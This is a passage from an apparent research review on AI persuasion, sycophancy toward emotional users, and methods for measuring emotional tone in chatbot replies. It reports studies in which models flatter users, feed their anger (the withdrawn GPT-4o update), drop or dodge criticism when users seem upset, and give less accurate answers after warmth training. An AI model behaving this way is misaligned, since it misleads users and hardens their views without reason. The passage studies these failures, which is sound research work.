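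Besides facts, the no-facts prompt banned rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking and every other kind of persuasion based on reasons. The resulting conversations contained less evidence, as intended, but they also did less to make people think through the question or to answer objections in advance. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* adds that such a ban may make a model perform worse in general. One sample reply seems unlikely to convince many people in any tone, because it compares Carney to a captain steering a ship through turbulent waters and then, a few sentences later, to a gardener.

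The remaining 2.46 points may mean that a model can persuade people without much evidence or argument. Its warmth, metaphors or vague claims could be responsible. The captain reply, for example, also credits Carney with a proven track record. Participants may also have been obliging. They knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and the 2.46 points are the change from before the conversation to after it, with no neutral conversation for comparison.

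### Slowing the AI down

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with the top performers from an online persuasion tournament, 56 elite competitive debaters (including four world champions), and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues and had three weeks to prepare, and the best of them could win £1,000. AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

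A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. So in a second experiment, the researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater and write replies of about 50 words. They also let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI beat these coached debaters by 4.1 points without the limits on speed and length, and tied with them under those limits.

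The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference between AI and humans. The number of claims was also more closely related to persuasion than the number of words was.

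Participants' ratings of their conversation partner also support this explanation. When the AI had to write less, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much.

This is the best evidence for the information view, because the researchers changed what the AI could write and its lead disappeared. However, they changed length and speed, and a reply that is five times longer contains more sympathy and emphasis as well as more information. People also felt less well understood after the change, which suggests that some of the sympathy and emphasis was lost too. An experiment that held length and tone constant and varied only the number of facts would be more convincing.

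It's also unclear why the number of claims matters. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take many arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If the last explanation is right, the rent control findings could sway a reader who doesn't take any of them in. The effect would then come from the impression the reply makes, and tone also contributes to that impression.

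Some of the evidence fits this last explanation. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. Participants were also very bad at noticing when their partner had made things up.

The persuasive effects last longer than most feelings. In the 2025 experiments with 707 issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When researchers contacted participants from the contest with experts again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. By contrast, anger stopped affecting decisions after ten minutes in Gneezy and Imas's experiment, although an opinion can outlast the emotion behind it.

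### Newer models and the information prompt

If information is what persuades, telling any model to use more of it should make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports two experiments, on the minimum wage and immigrants' college tuition, that tested this on 19,145 people using the information prompt from the 2025 study. The table shows how many percentage points each prompt added to the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

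| Model | Developer | Basic prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4, first experiment | xAI | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4, second experiment | xAI | 10.4 | 13.7 |

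On average, the information prompt made no difference. The gains for Claude and Grok are small enough to be chance, but the loss for GPT-4.1 is too large for that, and GPT-5 lost almost half its persuasive effect. GPT-5 with the basic prompt was the most persuasive combination of model and prompt in the second experiment.

The researchers also had an AI model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Conversations with more named sources, evidence and numbers did not change opinions more than others. Opinions changed most when the model urged the person to do something, such as contact a representative, and least when it challenged or rebutted the person.

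These ratings are weak evidence about causes. A model has more to rebut when the person disagrees with it, and it is more likely to suggest signing a petition once the person has been persuaded. The rating for sources and numbers also isn't a count of claims, so a conversation could contain dozens of facts and still score low because the model cited nobody.

The table is harder to dismiss. Its results may differ from the earlier ones because a newer model already uses plenty of facts, and telling it to concentrate on them crowds out other things it does well. The choice of issues could also matter, since Americans have heard the arguments about the minimum wage for years, whereas some of the 707 issues in the British experiments were probably new to the people discussing them. Either way, the claim that facts persuade doesn't imply that more facts always persuade more.

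### How little emotion the experiments tried

None of these experiments compared a calm chatbot with an indignant one. Of the eight prompts in the 2025 study, storytelling and moral reframing come closest to an emotional appeal, but both change what the model talks about. The results therefore show that facts persuade more than stories, but not whether facts persuade more when presented calmly than when presented angrily. Experiments that change the tone while keeping the argument fixed are a better test of that.

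Lin and colleagues had two AI models rate how much each conversation used 27 persuasion strategies, including "stimulate anger" and "stimulate enthusiasm". Vargiu and Nai report that emotional appeals were among the strategies the chatbots used less, and were less persuasive than facts.

But the chatbots had little opportunity to express anger. Both the standard prompt and the no-facts prompt told them to be positive and respectful. In one Polish condition, the researchers left out the instructions about manner, but the models still mostly used the same strategies. Because the models rarely expressed anger, the experiments provide little evidence about how well it persuades. The few conversations that did contain anger may also have been unusual in other ways. For example, a model might have mentioned voters' outrage because the participant had brought it up first.

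In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues measured conviction, one aspect of tone, by counting emphatic words, such as "absolutely", and hedges, such as "perhaps". An earlier study had found that emphatic words partly explained why an AI model out-persuaded people who were paid to persuade. This time the AI used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than its human opponents, and taking both into account did not reduce its lead. This suggests that an AI doesn't need an emphatic tone to out-persuade people. But the researchers gave the AI the information prompt and never tested an emotional version, so we don't know whether more emphasis would have helped or hurt.

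Tone could also affect how much people trust the facts. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message saying the model was biased against their party. The conversation reduced their belief in the misconception 28% less than it did for people who had read a neutral message.

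An indignant reply might also make users think the chatbot is biased against them, if it sounds partisan. But the correction kept most of its effect even when people had been told outright that the model was against their side, and a hint of bias in the wording would probably weaken it less. Although the experiment tested beliefs rather than policy preferences, it suggests that facts can persuade people who have been given a reason to distrust the source.

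### From opinions to signatures

Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily make them act on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition, with their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, persuasive AI conversations produced substantially more signatures than neutral conversations.

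The second experiment compared eight prompts, and this time one was openly emotional. It instructed the model to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and descriptions of injustice. Another had the model concentrate on facts about the issue, and others had it ask people to make a specific plan or to imagine regretting that they had done nothing.

Facts about the issue were among the most effective ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. They increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with about 20 for the other prompts and 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. The emotional prompt increased signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 points, at least as much as the facts but less than the combination. Like the stories and moral appeals in the 2025 study, it changed the model's content as well as its tone.

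Across the eight prompts, how much a prompt changed opinions did not reliably predict how many signatures it produced. Where participants said they had learned more, their opinions had changed more, but they were no more likely to sign.

These results support the information view for policy preferences, because they again link changes of opinion to what people learned. They also show its limits. An emotional reply about rent control could leave a reader's opinion unchanged and still make them more likely to sign a petition or attend a council meeting, an effect that a study measuring only opinions would miss.

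Some kinds of information may still be good at getting people to act. In the last part of the contest with experts, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI explained what individual donations achieve, and people gave 14.7 pence more on average than after talking to a professional canvasser. They rated the AI higher than the canvassers for information, for stirring their emotions, and on everything else the researchers asked about, so these ratings may mostly reflect having been convinced.

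In the petition experiments, opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. The tenant who is furious about a rent increase may well already support rent control. If so, 16 studies in its favour would do little to change their opinion, but a chatbot that agreed with them might make them more willing to act on it.

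## The case that the main risk is agreeing with an angry user

People who worry about sycophancy think a model that simply agrees with an angry user is a greater danger than one that sounds indignant itself. Even if developers removed all indignation from their models' replies, a tenant furious about a rent increase would still be angry while forming an opinion about rent control.

Agreeing with an angry user can be the main risk only if users' emotion makes models more likely to agree with them, and that agreement changes what the users think. Researchers have mostly studied these two effects separately.

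### How training on approval leads to agreement

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to give useful replies. The second stage usually relies partly on people's ratings. Raters pick the better of two replies, or users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the developer trains the model to produce more of what people liked. This can teach the model to flatter people even if nobody asks for flattery. If people rate a reply slightly higher when it agrees with them, agreement raises the score just as accuracy does, and the rating doesn't show which of the two raised it.

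*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives this kind of training as one reason chatbots are overly agreeable. A chatbot will probably say yes to a user who asks whether films are getting longer, and also to one who asks whether they are getting shorter. Anger presumably makes the problem worse, because someone furious with the council is unlikely to give a thumbs-up to a reply that defends it.

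The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model tried to please people by flattering them, but also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

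In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI explained that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that for this update it had focused too much on short-term feedback. When users rate a reply seconds after reading it, they know whether they like it but not whether they will later regret acting on it. OpenAI said it would change its training and its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to steer models away from sycophancy.

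The company is describing its own mistake, which makes its admission about anger more credible. Its account shows that a change in training can lead a model to feed users' anger, and 500 million people were using the service each week. But the company doesn't say what the users were angry about or whether any of them changed their minds about a policy.

### What models do when the user is upset

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to emotional users. It used 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, where Reddit users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 400 from r/TrueUnpopularOpinion, where users post views they expect others to dislike.

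The researchers gave each model two versions of every post. In the third-person version, they asked it to comment on what an unnamed narrator had done or said. In the first-person version, they sent the same text as if the user had written it. A model that condemns the narrator but not the user has changed its judgement to suit the user.

After judging the narrator of a conflict to be in the wrong, all seven models often dropped that judgement when the user was the narrator. The rate ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3. The reverse was much rarer. In one post, a juror recognized the defendant as a jerk from college, didn't disclose this and pushed the jury to convict. A model called the narrator's behaviour highly unethical, but when the user was the narrator, it said only that mentioning the connection might have been beneficial.

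Some of this gap may come from the prompts. The third-person version asked for an evaluation, while the first-person version contained only the post, and a model may not give a verdict unless asked. This problem doesn't affect the next comparison, where every post was in the first person and only the user's emotional state varied.

For that comparison, they added a line telling the model that the user had recently been feeling angry, sad, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic. On the conflict posts, all seven emotions made models drop their criticism more often. Loneliness had the largest average effect (12.9 percentage points), followed by distress (10.3). Joy had the smallest (7.8), so anger fell between joy and distress.

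The models behaved differently on the opinion posts, which are closer to politics. They hardly ever switched from disagreeing with an opinion to agreeing with it, however the user felt. When the user was angry or distressed, the models more often stopped taking a side. Some moved the discussion to a broader, less contentious theme, which Li and colleagues call *evasive sycophancy*.

GPT-4o showed the largest effect. When told that the user was angry, it switched from disagreeing to taking no stance 63.2 percentage points more often than when it was told nothing about the user's mood. That figure comes from few posts, because GPT-4o had disagreed with only about 38 of the 400 opinions to begin with. Claude's stance on the opinion posts barely changed with the user's mood.

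If a model treated the tenant this way, it would reply about how stressful housing costs are and leave out the 16 studies. These models did comment on the same opinions when the opinions were presented as a third party's, so the omission can't be defended by saying that a chatbot should stay out of political arguments. An angry user therefore hears less criticism of an opinion than a calm one does and, if information is what persuades people, is less likely to reconsider it.

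The study tested incidental anger, since the line about the user's mood had nothing to do with the post, and this limits how well its results apply to politics. The tenant is angry about the very thing they are asking about. That kind of anger may be harder for a model to sidestep, or may make it more likely to agree.

*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini for feedback on arguments, maths solutions and poems, with and without an added sentence expressing anger, joy, insecurity or encouragement. The same model then judged which feedback was more positive. A score of 0.5 means the emotion made no difference, and a higher score means it made the feedback more positive.

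When AI wrote the sentences added to arguments, the scores were 0.66 for joy, 0.62 for encouragement, 0.56 for anger and 0.22 for insecurity, so cheerful users got warmer feedback than angry ones. The pattern was less consistent when people wrote the sentences, with encouragement scoring slightly below anger for both maths and poems. The researchers didn't test whether any of the differences could be due to chance, and they used one small model to write the prompts, answer them and grade the answers.

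A positivity score also can't separate agreement from tone. When a cheerful message gets a cheerful reply, the score rises even if the model's assessment of the argument is unchanged. And when an angry message gets a careful, non-committal reply, the score hardly changes, even though the reply leaves out criticism the user would otherwise have received.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Li and colleagues also found that positive emotions tended to turn a model's partial agreement into full agreement, while negative emotions generally made this shift less common. Models seem to agree more with happy users and disagree less with angry ones. Both are sycophancy, but a model that merely withholds its disagreement gives an angry user no new reason to hold their view.

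### Models trained to be warm

A user's anger can make a model more accommodating, and so can training it to sound friendly, as many developers do. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of such training in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They collected real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the result. Then they compared each warm model with its original on questions with checkable answers, including medical questions and questions about conspiracy theories.

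The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. When a question included a false belief, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'.

The researchers also added statements of emotion to the questions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but when the user expressed anger, it didn't differ significantly from the gap for questions with no emotion. This is the second study in which anger had a smaller effect than a more vulnerable emotion. The most likely explanation is that people comfort someone who is sad but argue with someone who is angry, and that models have learned this from human writing.

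Training the models on a different style didn't cause the errors by itself. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, and those models did about as well as the original models or better. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they also instructed two models to be warm instead of training them. Errors rose again, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

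This makes it harder to treat tone and content as separate. An experimenter can write two rent control replies that differ only in tone, but a developer who trains a model to be warmer may also change which facts it gives. The questions in this study had right answers, though, unlike "Should my city adopt rent control?" A warm model might misreport the 16 studies to an unhappy tenant, or it might report them accurately and recommend rent control anyway.

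Chatbots designed for friendship or romance, such as Replika, express the most warmth. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 conversations shared by users of these products and found patterns of emotional mirroring similar to those between people who are growing close. Users chose which conversations to share, so the sample may contain more intense exchanges than usual. Mirroring is less objectionable when a user describes a lonely weekend than when they blame a politician. OpenAI's evaluation of political bias, for example, penalises replies that escalate a user's charged political language.

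A model can also adopt a user's politics without any emotion. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) use the term *perspective sycophancy* for answers that reflect the user's viewpoint. They gave models two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that answers moved towards a person's views only when the model could infer those views accurately. Anger may make views easier to infer. "My landlord is robbing me" reveals much more about someone's likely position on rent control than "What does rent control do?" The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found that the perspective a message is written from and how certain its author sounds affect how sycophantic the reply is.

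### Whether agreement makes opinions more extreme

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiments on people. In three experiments, 3,285 Americans talked with a chatbot about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. The researchers told some chatbots to affirm the participant's view and others to question it. A control group talked with a chatbot about owning cats and dogs.

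Conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them. The disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Average opinion might not show these changes, because people on opposite sides of an issue move in opposite directions.

In the third experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), the researchers tried to find out which part of sycophancy was responsible for its effects. They split the sycophantic chatbots into two groups, one that gave people facts supporting their side and one that validated their views without giving facts. They split the disagreeable chatbots in the same way, and used models from three developers.

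Attitudes became more extreme and more certain mainly because of the one-sided facts, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. This counts against the idea that a sympathetic tone hardens opinions by itself, and it fits well with the evidence that people are persuaded mostly by information. It also suggests that validation may bring people back to a chatbot whose choice of facts then makes them more extreme. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they had little reason to be wary of the sycophantic ones.

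One-sided facts can mislead even a careful reader. Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that rent control would help their city, and a chatbot shows them three findings in its favour. If the user considers each finding twice as likely to turn up if rent control would help as if it wouldn't, their odds should double three times, from 3:2 to 12:1, making them 92% sure. But if the chatbot would have picked three favourable findings either way, the user should still be at 60%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* argues more generally that replies chosen to fit a belief make people more certain of it without bringing them any closer to the truth.

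Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts, where people are more likely to be upset. In one experiment, 800 people each had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. Those given a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those given a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

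Another of their experiments varied tone and agreement separately. The 804 participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. The reply's style was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Participants felt much more in the right when the reply took their side. Style made no significant difference to that, or to their willingness to make amends. The warm style included emotion and informality but not indignation, so mirroring a user's anger could still have an effect. Still, together with the results on validation and facts, the experiment suggests that a chatbot's agreement affects opinions more than its tone does.

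*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) gives the strongest reason to doubt that sycophancy polarizes people in practice. In an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average, which most of the experts surveyed had not expected. The model was sycophantic by the study's measures, since it flattered people and offered more considerations on their side than on the other. Making it more sycophantic weakened the moderating effect, but the information in the advice generally had more effect than the flattery.

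This result may differ from the others partly because of the instructions. Rathje and colleagues told their sycophantic chatbots to affirm people, while Schwardmann's baseline model was about as sycophantic as leading models normally are. The subject probably matters too. In a quarrel between friends, the chatbot has little information beyond what the user has told it. On rent control it can draw on 16 studies, so even a rather flattering reply can include something an angry tenant doesn't want to hear.

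That protection depends on the model mentioning the studies. If it stays silent when users are angry, as several models did with unpopular opinions, the people who could most use the information won't get it. No experiment here tested the whole sequence, from a user's anger about a policy, through the model's reply, to the user's opinion afterwards. There is good evidence that models soften their replies for emotional users and that one-sided facts make opinions more extreme, but much less evidence that anger leads models to supply such facts.

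### Acknowledging anger without endorsing its target

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) argue in *FIGS* that making models ignore feelings altogether to stop them from agreeing with users would replace one failure with another. Their test scores each conversation on two axes. The sycophancy axis measures whether the model's judgements follow the evidence. The *calibrated validation* axis measures whether the model acknowledges what the user has shared, describes it accurately and leaves the user's decisions to the user.

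Their own example is a team lead who is angry about a colleague's missed deadline, but the same rules work for a political message:

> My rent just went up by a third and I'm furious. The council is obviously in the landlords' pockets. Help me write a post saying so, and saying that rent control would fix this.

The message contains a feeling, an accusation, a claim about policy and a request. Only the feeling is something the user knows better than anyone else. The table shows four possible replies and how they would probably score.

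| Reply | Sycophancy | Calibrated validation |
|---|---|---|
| "A rise that steep would make most people furious. I'd leave out the line about the council, since a rent increase doesn't show that anyone was bought. Rent control would lower rents in the homes it covers, but most studies find that less gets built. Here's a draft that says what happened to you." | Pass | Pass |
| "You have every right to be furious. The council has sold you out, and rent control would fix this. Here's your post." | Fail | Pass |
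| "The accusation is unsupported. Of 16 studies of new construction, 11 found a decrease. A corrected draft follows." | Pass | Fail |
| "Here's your post: 'Our corrupt council works for landlords. Rent control now!'" | Fail | Fail |

The first two replies are equally sympathetic, but they say different things about the council and about rent control. A reply can acknowledge a user's anger by saying "You're furious" without agreeing that "The council has sold you out." The second statement is a claim about other people, and the user's fury isn't evidence for it.

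Emotional mirroring blurs the distinction between sympathy and judgement. A reply that opens with "What a disgrace!" sounds sympathetic, but it also blames a landlord whose reasons nobody has heard. The rules require blame to be in proportion to the evidence, so a strict judge could mark the reply down even if every fact that followed was correct.

The rules also cover pushback from the user. The model fails if it starts calling the council corrupt after the tenant writes "I need you on my side", because the tenant has given it no new reason to change its position. It also fails if it keeps its position after the tenant produces records showing that councillors took money from landlords. Calling the tenant "traumatized" would fail on the other axis, since the tenant said nothing about trauma.

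Pulipaka and colleagues ran 500 conversations, each with five messages from a simulated user, on eight models. With ordinary instructions, the models failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the scenarios that tested sycophancy. Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic model, failed 26.4% of the scenarios that tested validation, while the other seven failed at most 5.5%.

The researchers then told the models to prioritize accuracy. Gemini's sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its validation failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. When a third set of instructions asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, Gemini failed 24.9% of the sycophancy scenarios, and none of the four models tested failed more than 2 of the 110 validation scenarios. The researchers had written this third set to do well on their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

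The failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers made the scenarios difficult and favoured ones that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had already failed. The timing of the failures is more informative. The judge cited 94% of the sycophancy failures in replies after the model's first. Li and colleagues looked at only one reply per post, so they may have underestimated how far models give way to a user who stays angry over several messages.

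## How emotional tone in model outputs is measured

Researchers have to score a model's replies before they can say that it mirrors anger or softens criticism. Pulipaka and colleagues used a judge with written rules, one of four common methods.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | The reply's words and punctuation | Usually one valence score, often from -1 to 1 |
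| Trained emotion classifier | The reply | A probability for each of several emotions, or predicted valence and arousal |
| Language model with a rubric | The reply, often the user's prompt, and written scoring rules | A score or label, sometimes with reasons |
| Human ratings | The reply and a scale | Each person's rating of valence and arousal |

### Word lists

The simplest method is to look up each word of a reply in a list of scored words. VADER, a program made for social media, uses a list of about 7,500 entries that people rated from -4 (most negative) to 4 (most positive). It adds up the scores and adjusts them for exclamation marks, capitals and words like "very" and "not". It then converts the sum, x, to a score between -1 and 1 using the formula x ÷ √(x² + 15). A reply whose only listed word scores 3 gets 3 ÷ √24, or 0.61.

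This formula can exaggerate the emotion in long texts. A 300-word reply containing 12 mildly positive words, each scoring 1, gets 12 ÷ √159, or 0.95, much higher than a short, delighted one. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) used VADER and found that chat written by language models was significantly more positive than chat between people. If the models also wrote longer messages, some of the difference could come from length.

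Word lists also miss feelings that no single word expresses. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) describes survey answers about the most important problem facing the country. One answer, "They should give the government back to the people", counted as emotional, although none of its words names a feeling. Some texts contain no listed words at all, a problem Bestvater and Monroe discuss in the appendix to *Sentiment is Not Stance*.

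### Trained classifiers

An emotion classifier is a model trained on texts labeled by emotion. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) used one that gives each text a probability for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. Its training texts came from Twitter, Reddit, students' reports of their own feelings and television dialogue.

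Xu and colleagues treated these probabilities as measures of intensity, which is risky because a classifier can assign a 95% probability of anger to a mildly irritated sentence. The seven probabilities also add up to 1, so a reply that is both furious and frightened can't score high on both anger and fear.

Other classifiers predict valence and arousal directly. In *Don't Get Too Excited*, Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) used one trained on 34 datasets in 13 languages. Such classifiers predict valence more accurately than arousal because the people who label the training texts disagree more about arousal. Lower accuracy on arousal makes it harder to distinguish anger from sadness, since valence alone doesn't separate them.

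Tone is hard to measure in political answers. Hamborg and Donnay, in *NewsMTSC*, point out that most research on sentiment towards a particular target has used reviews and social media, where people express their feelings openly. News articles are less explicit, and so are most chatbot replies. Bodara, Mushfiq and Siddiqui (2025), in *Bias Beneath the Tone*, found that classifiers made the most errors on replies with positive wording and a negative message, such as polite disagreement or a gentle warning. A friendly reply telling a tenant that rent control may reduce building presents both difficulties, because its sentiment towards rent control is implicit and its wording is more positive than its message.

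The validation figures in that study are weaker than they look. With loose labelling rules, accuracy was above 96%, but *macro-F1* was only 0.66 to 0.80. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives every category equal weight, so it falls when a classifier does well on the most common tone and badly on the rare ones. It rose to between 0.84 and 0.92 under stricter rules that left out ambiguous replies. The labels came from another classifier, not from people, so even a score of 0.92 shows only that one program can reproduce another's labels on the easier cases.

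### Language models as graders

A language model can score a reply against a *rubric*, a set of written instructions such as "rate from 1 to 5 how much anger this reply expresses". The model needs no special training for this, and the rubric can describe exactly the quality the researcher wants to measure.

Researchers usually check these measurements by testing whether different graders agree. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether pairs of replies were equally helpful to opposing political sides. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human raters in a similar test agreed on 85%.

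But most pairs were even-handed, so two graders that nearly always answered "even-handed" would also agree most of the time. A statistic called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this, with 0 meaning that graders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 meaning that they always agree. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* reports a kappa of 0.76 between the two Claude models, but only 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Those last two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.55 implies that they would have agreed on about 82% by chance.

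Graders can also agree and both be wrong, especially if they come from the same developer. Bodara and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models prefer text written in a machine-like style, which could lead every grader to favour the same kind of reply. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that a manual check of a disagreement between graders found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them had avoided the request.

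A grader's instructions can distort its scores too. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested how well models playing different characters label the sentiment of 30 topics. Giving a model a strong political role could make its labels less accurate. Political topics were harder to label even without a role, and several of the larger models missed many of the positive ones.

### Human ratings

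People usually rate valence and arousal on a scale such as the *Self-Assessment Manikin*. It shows a row of figures from frowning to smiling for valence, and another from sleepy to wide awake for arousal. Each row has five steps.

Researchers judge the other methods against human ratings, but these are slow, expensive and inconsistent. Raters also have their own political views. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Such perceptions help researchers learn how replies come across, but a rater who thinks a reply is biased may also find it smug or hostile. An auditor should therefore recruit raters from both the left and the right and not tell them which prompt each reply answered.

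### Topic, stance and the reader's feelings

Any of these methods can produce a score that reflects a reply's topic rather than its tone. A word list will score even a calm reply about evictions as negative because it mentions debt and homelessness, and a classifier may label it sad. If an auditor compares that reply with one about parks, the difference in scores may come entirely from the topic. It's safer to compare replies on the same topic, or to score a plain statement of the same facts as a baseline.

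Auditors also mistake stance for sentiment, the usual term for the valence a text expresses. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) compared the two in tweets that people had labelled for both. Only about 35% of the tweets in favour of something were positive in sentiment. The association between stance and sentiment was 0.12 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect match).

A neutral tone isn't evidence of neutral politics. According to *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026), even openly activist sources score as mostly neutral, because much of what they post is news and announcements.

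Terms for emotional tone and stance can overlap, so a reader has to check what the researchers scored. *Stay Tuned*, for example, defines stance detection as estimating the "emotive tone" of a text towards a topic. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that researchers classified about 148,000 AI-written texts on Swedish politics as positive, negative or neutral, then compared these labels with the parties' positions. "Negative" therefore meant opposed to a proposal, not gloomy or angry.

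*ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* mistakes the position an answer takes for its emotional tone. GPT-4 answered 52 questions, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, and then rated its own answers. It rated only 11.5% of its answers to the negatively worded questions as negative, and the paper concludes that GPT-4 responds to users' negativity with a more positive tone. But GPT-4 was instructed to rate whether each answer took an affirmative, negative or neutral position on the question. Under those instructions, a warm explanation that AI can't replace teachers counts as negative.

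The wordings also differed in more than tone. "It's obvious that coffee improves concentration" and "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration" make opposite claims, so the results are better evidence of whether GPT-4 agrees with users than of how it responds to their tone. On sensitive topics such as justice and drugs, 67% of the answers to negative wordings were negative, compared with 8% for neutral wordings and none for positive ones. The abstract says the answers on these topics hardly changed, but the paper's table shows they did.

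Finally, readers may not feel the emotion a reply expresses. Fazzi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people talked with emotional virtual characters. The characters' valence carried over to participants, but their arousal didn't, even though participants could recognize it. Rating how angry a reply sounds is therefore different from measuring how angry it makes readers, which requires asking people who have read it.

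### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model writes more cheerfully for one side in politics. They write 200 pairs of prompts that differ only in the political side they ask for, such as a request for a paragraph in favour of rent control and a request for one against it. They send each prompt in a new conversation and score the valence of each reply from -1 to 1. For each pair, they subtract the conservative score from the liberal score.

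In this invented example, the 200 differences have an average of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one set of prompts to another, is 0.6 ÷ √200, or about 0.042. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, from about 0.04 to 0.20.

Because the interval doesn't include zero, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The auditor can conclude that, on prompts like these, the model's replies get somewhat higher valence scores on the liberal side. The gap is small compared with the variation between pairs, so if the differences follow a bell curve, the conservative side still gets the higher score in about 42% of pairs.

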